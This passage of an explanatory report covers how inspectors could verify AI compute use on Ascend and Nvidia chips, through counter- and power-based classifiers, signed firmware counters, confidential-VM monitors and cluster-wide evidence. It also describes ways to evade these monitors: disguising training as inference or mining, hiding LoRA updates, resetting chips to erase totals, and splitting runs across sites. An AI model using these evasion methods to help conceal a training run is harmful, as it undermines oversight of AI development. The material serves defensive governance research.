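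They also tried to defeat the classifier. Over five rounds, they designed 20 families of disguises, such as slowing the clock, imitating cryptocurrency mining or spreading a few training steps among many inference requests. After each round, they retrained the classifier on the new disguises. To estimate how it would handle an unforeseen disguise, they left one family out of the training data at a time and tested the classifier on that family.

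Gargiulo and Kulp used their own current sensor instead of the counters. They clamped it around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and sampled it 10 million times per second. The owner's software cannot change these readings because they do not pass through it.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine built-in counters | Current in the power cable |
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia GPU models | One Nvidia H200 |
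| Data | 1,404 runs | 1,610 recordings of five seconds each |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 97%, on undisguised work |
| Detection of unfamiliar disguises | 95.2% on average; 43–87% when the evader knew how the classifier worked | At least 99% for three methods; 48–88% for the fourth |

The disguise that was hardest to detect in both studies used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each update is short, and the evader hid the updates among long stretches of inference. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection to at least 98 percent by adding a rule that checks for the brief drop in power when a model updates its weights. They had seen this disguise when they wrote the rule, so the rule might miss a new disguise.

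In the power-cable tests, disguises also reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent compared with ordinary full training. At 69 percent, a one-month job would take more than three months. A laboratory racing its competitors might find that delay unacceptable, though one with plenty of spare chips might tolerate it.

False alarms could be a bigger problem in practice. Rahman and Tajdari report a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent. If that rate held for 1,000 cards running only inference, each check would wrongly flag about 31. Repeating the check would help only if the errors were random, and an unusual program that isn't training may look like training every time. The inspectorate could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more training.

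Neither study tested an Ascend. Ascend's tools offer close equivalents of most of the nine counters, so a similar classifier seems feasible, but someone would have to train it on Ascend chips. A classifier trained on only one of Nvidia's consumer GPUs was often less than 50 percent accurate on data-centre GPUs. A classifier trained on eight GPU models was at least 99 percent accurate on a ninth, but all nine models came from the same company.

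The power probe would need neither firmware nor keys from Huawei, so inspectors could use it even if Huawei refused to help. They would have to reach every monitored card and stop the owner from moving the probe or adding other electrical loads to the cable. Chips that share a circuit board, as in large Ascend servers, may not have separate power cables to clamp.

An inspectorate that trusts neither the host nor the accelerator could try to infer activity from how the chip responds to test computations. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) found that changes in timing and memory delays can reveal patterns of use on GPUs, because other work competes for the same resources. Such tests could help expose a busy chip that reports being idle, but they provide weaker evidence of what the other work is.

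### A monitor inside a confidential virtual machine

The design closest to Huawei's released products puts a small monitoring program in the same cVM as the laboratory's job, with the Ascend card passed through to that cVM. The monitor reads the card's counters from the guest's driver, hashes each program before it starts, and signs a summary with a key bound to the cVM's token. The inspectorate approves the whole guest image in advance, including any classifier in it.

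The laboratory's code must have fewer privileges than the monitor, because code with root access to the guest could alter the driver and falsify every later reading. The laboratory could run its code in a container while the monitor runs outside it. This would also suit Huawei's ascend-dmi tool, which displays some items as "Unknown" inside a container, according to Huawei.

A monitor in this position can check whether a program is on an agreed list, which is much harder to evade than a classifier that guesses the kind of work from power use. Researchers change their code constantly, so a workable compromise might be to apply the list only to large jobs and use the classifier for small experiments.

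Huawei would have to extend passthrough from single-card inference to its training chips and to several cards at once. It would also have to let the guest cVM authenticate the card, so that a counterfeit could not supply the readings. Even with both changes, the cVM's report would cover only the cards assigned to it.

### Firmware that signs its own counters

If the NPU signed its own readings, the host could delay or discard them but not change them. In the simplest version, the firmware keeps a running total c of the operations performed since the last restart, and a count b of restarts. When an inspectorate sends a nonce n, the chip returns

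r = Sign_NPU(n, m, b, c),

where m is the measurement of its firmware. The difference between two totals gives the work done between two requests, so the inspectorate doesn't need to sample the chip every second.

The restart count matters because an owner could otherwise erase part of the record unnoticed. Huawei says npu-smi can reset the chip on the Atlas 300I. If an owner trained for ten days, reset the chip and then ran inference for twenty, the total would cover only the last twenty days. The inspectorate could tell from the higher restart count that some work was missing, but not how much. To preserve the full total, the firmware would have to save it in storage that survives a restart and that the owner cannot roll back.

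Huawei would need to write new firmware, give it access to counters in the AI Cores and provide a command for requesting the signed result. The chips already measure utilisation, and the Atlas 350 apparently has a function for signed evidence, so this looks like a moderate extension of existing features. But if the cores have no suitable counter for arithmetic, the firmware could only estimate the number of operations.

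If the firmware reports accurately and the keys have not been copied, signed totals would establish how much computation a chip did, but not what kind. To identify the kind, the chip could also sign a series of power, memory and utilisation readings, and the inspectorate could run a classifier on them. Rahman and Tajdari make their results for hardware owners conditional on protections of this type: a way to read the counters that the owner cannot tamper with, a signed channel that prevents replay, and attested monitoring software. None of these is documented for Ascend's counters.

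### Checking the tasks before they run

GuardAIn, the Zurich prototype, checks a sequence of tasks against authentication codes before the NPU runs it. The same check could help show whether the chip is training a model or running inference, because a training sequence contains a backward pass and a weight update, which an inference sequence normally lacks.

For governance, the inspectorate would examine the operator programs and their order, and then approve a code for the sequence. The NPU would run only approved sequences, or would run anything but record what it ran. After a month, it would sign a list of the sequences and the number of times it had run each one. If a sequence takes F operations and the chip ran it k times, the total is

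C = k × F.

A chip that ran a sequence of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations 500,000 times would have done 10²¹ operations, about as many as each card in the earlier example. One signed record could therefore show both the amount and the kind of computation without a classifier.

The chip can perform the check only if it receives the whole sequence of tasks in advance. According to Dhar and colleagues, software can send tasks to an accelerator all at once or one at a time as each becomes ready. Sending them one at a time is convenient for research, but it prevents the chip from checking the complete calculation before it starts.

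Huawei would have to turn the prototype's changes to the firmware, driver and runtime software into a product. It would also need to accept an inspectorate's key, add the signed record, and make the check work across many chips. The inspectorate would still have to understand every operator program, because a program labelled as matrix multiplication could also do other things.

Even a correct record would leave some doubt about a computation's purpose. Fine-tuning an old model and training a new one can use the same sequence. Some methods also improve a model using forward passes alone, though usually much less efficiently. A laboratory could therefore train a model by repeatedly running an approved inference sequence with slightly different weights, and the record would show no training.

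### How much the inspectorate needs to see

A TEE hides a job from outsiders, but software inside it can monitor the job and release only a narrow statement about it. For example, the software might sign "fewer than 10²¹ operations this month, no training" without revealing the model, the data or the raw readings. The laboratory and the inspectorate would both examine the software's code, and an attestation report would show that this code was running.

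Detailed telemetry is harder to share safely, so GuardAIn switches off the NPU's performance monitoring. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers recovered neural networks' structure and weights from physical signals. A recording with 10 million samples per second could therefore expose secrets that a monthly total would not. If inspectors used a power probe, the laboratory would reasonably want a sealed device on site to classify the signal and then delete the recording.

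A total reported every second would record the laboratory's working habits, whereas a monthly total reveals little. The monitor should therefore enforce a minimum interval between answers, so that the inspectorate cannot build a detailed record from many small questions.

Huawei already has commercial reasons to build something similar. The foreword to its white paper says that auditors increasingly need evidence that a company's computations are accurate and trustworthy. A later chapter describes minimal, verifiable records of important operations, meant to satisfy regulators without exposing users' data. A foreign inspectorate could use the same general approach to monitor a treaty.

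### Why a large run needs evidence from the whole cluster

At the assumed rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 96,000 cards 30 days. Each card would do about 10²¹ operations, the same as if 96,000 customers were each running a small job on one card. Correct reports from one card, or even a hundred, would not be enough to tell which was happening.

Clusters of this size are possible on Huawei's hardware. Huawei Cloud says it can connect 432 supernodes into one cluster of up to 160,000 cards, according to Huanqiu. At the same assumed rate, a cluster that large would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 18 days, so an inspectorate that collected reports once a month might not learn about the run until it had finished.

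To recognise one large job, the inspectorate must know which cards are working together. In a common form of training, each card processes different examples, then exchanges its proposed weight changes with the others before the next step, so the cards' network traffic rises and falls together. With signed readings and synchronised clocks, the inspectorate could group cards by these traffic patterns and add up the operations in each group. NPU Exporter already collects send and receive rates on training products, but doesn't sign them. Jobs that exchange updates only occasionally would be harder to recognise.

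In encouraging but small experiments, Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training on groups of up to eight GPUs. They attribute this partly to traffic between the GPUs. Their nine counters do not measure the direct links between GPUs, so the classifier must have detected the traffic through its effects on other readings. It is uncertain whether this would work across thousands of chips.

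Reinforcement learning makes evidence from the whole cluster even more important. In this kind of training, a model generates many answers, a scoring system rates them, and the laboratory uses the ratings to update the model's weights. Much of the work is generation, which a laboratory can put on separate cards that do only inference. An inspectorate that checked those cards for training would find only inference, even though the cluster as a whole was training a model. To detect the training, it would need to know where the answers went and whether the cards received new weights.

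A laboratory could also split a run between sites or cloud providers to keep each part below a reporting limit. The inspectorate would then have to combine totals from every site and provider and examine the links between sites. A cluster-wide signature of the kind Huawei Cloud plans for xEnclave could show which chips belonged to one protected group, but the inspectorate would also need signed counters to tell how much work the group did. The signature would cover only the chips the laboratory had put in the group.
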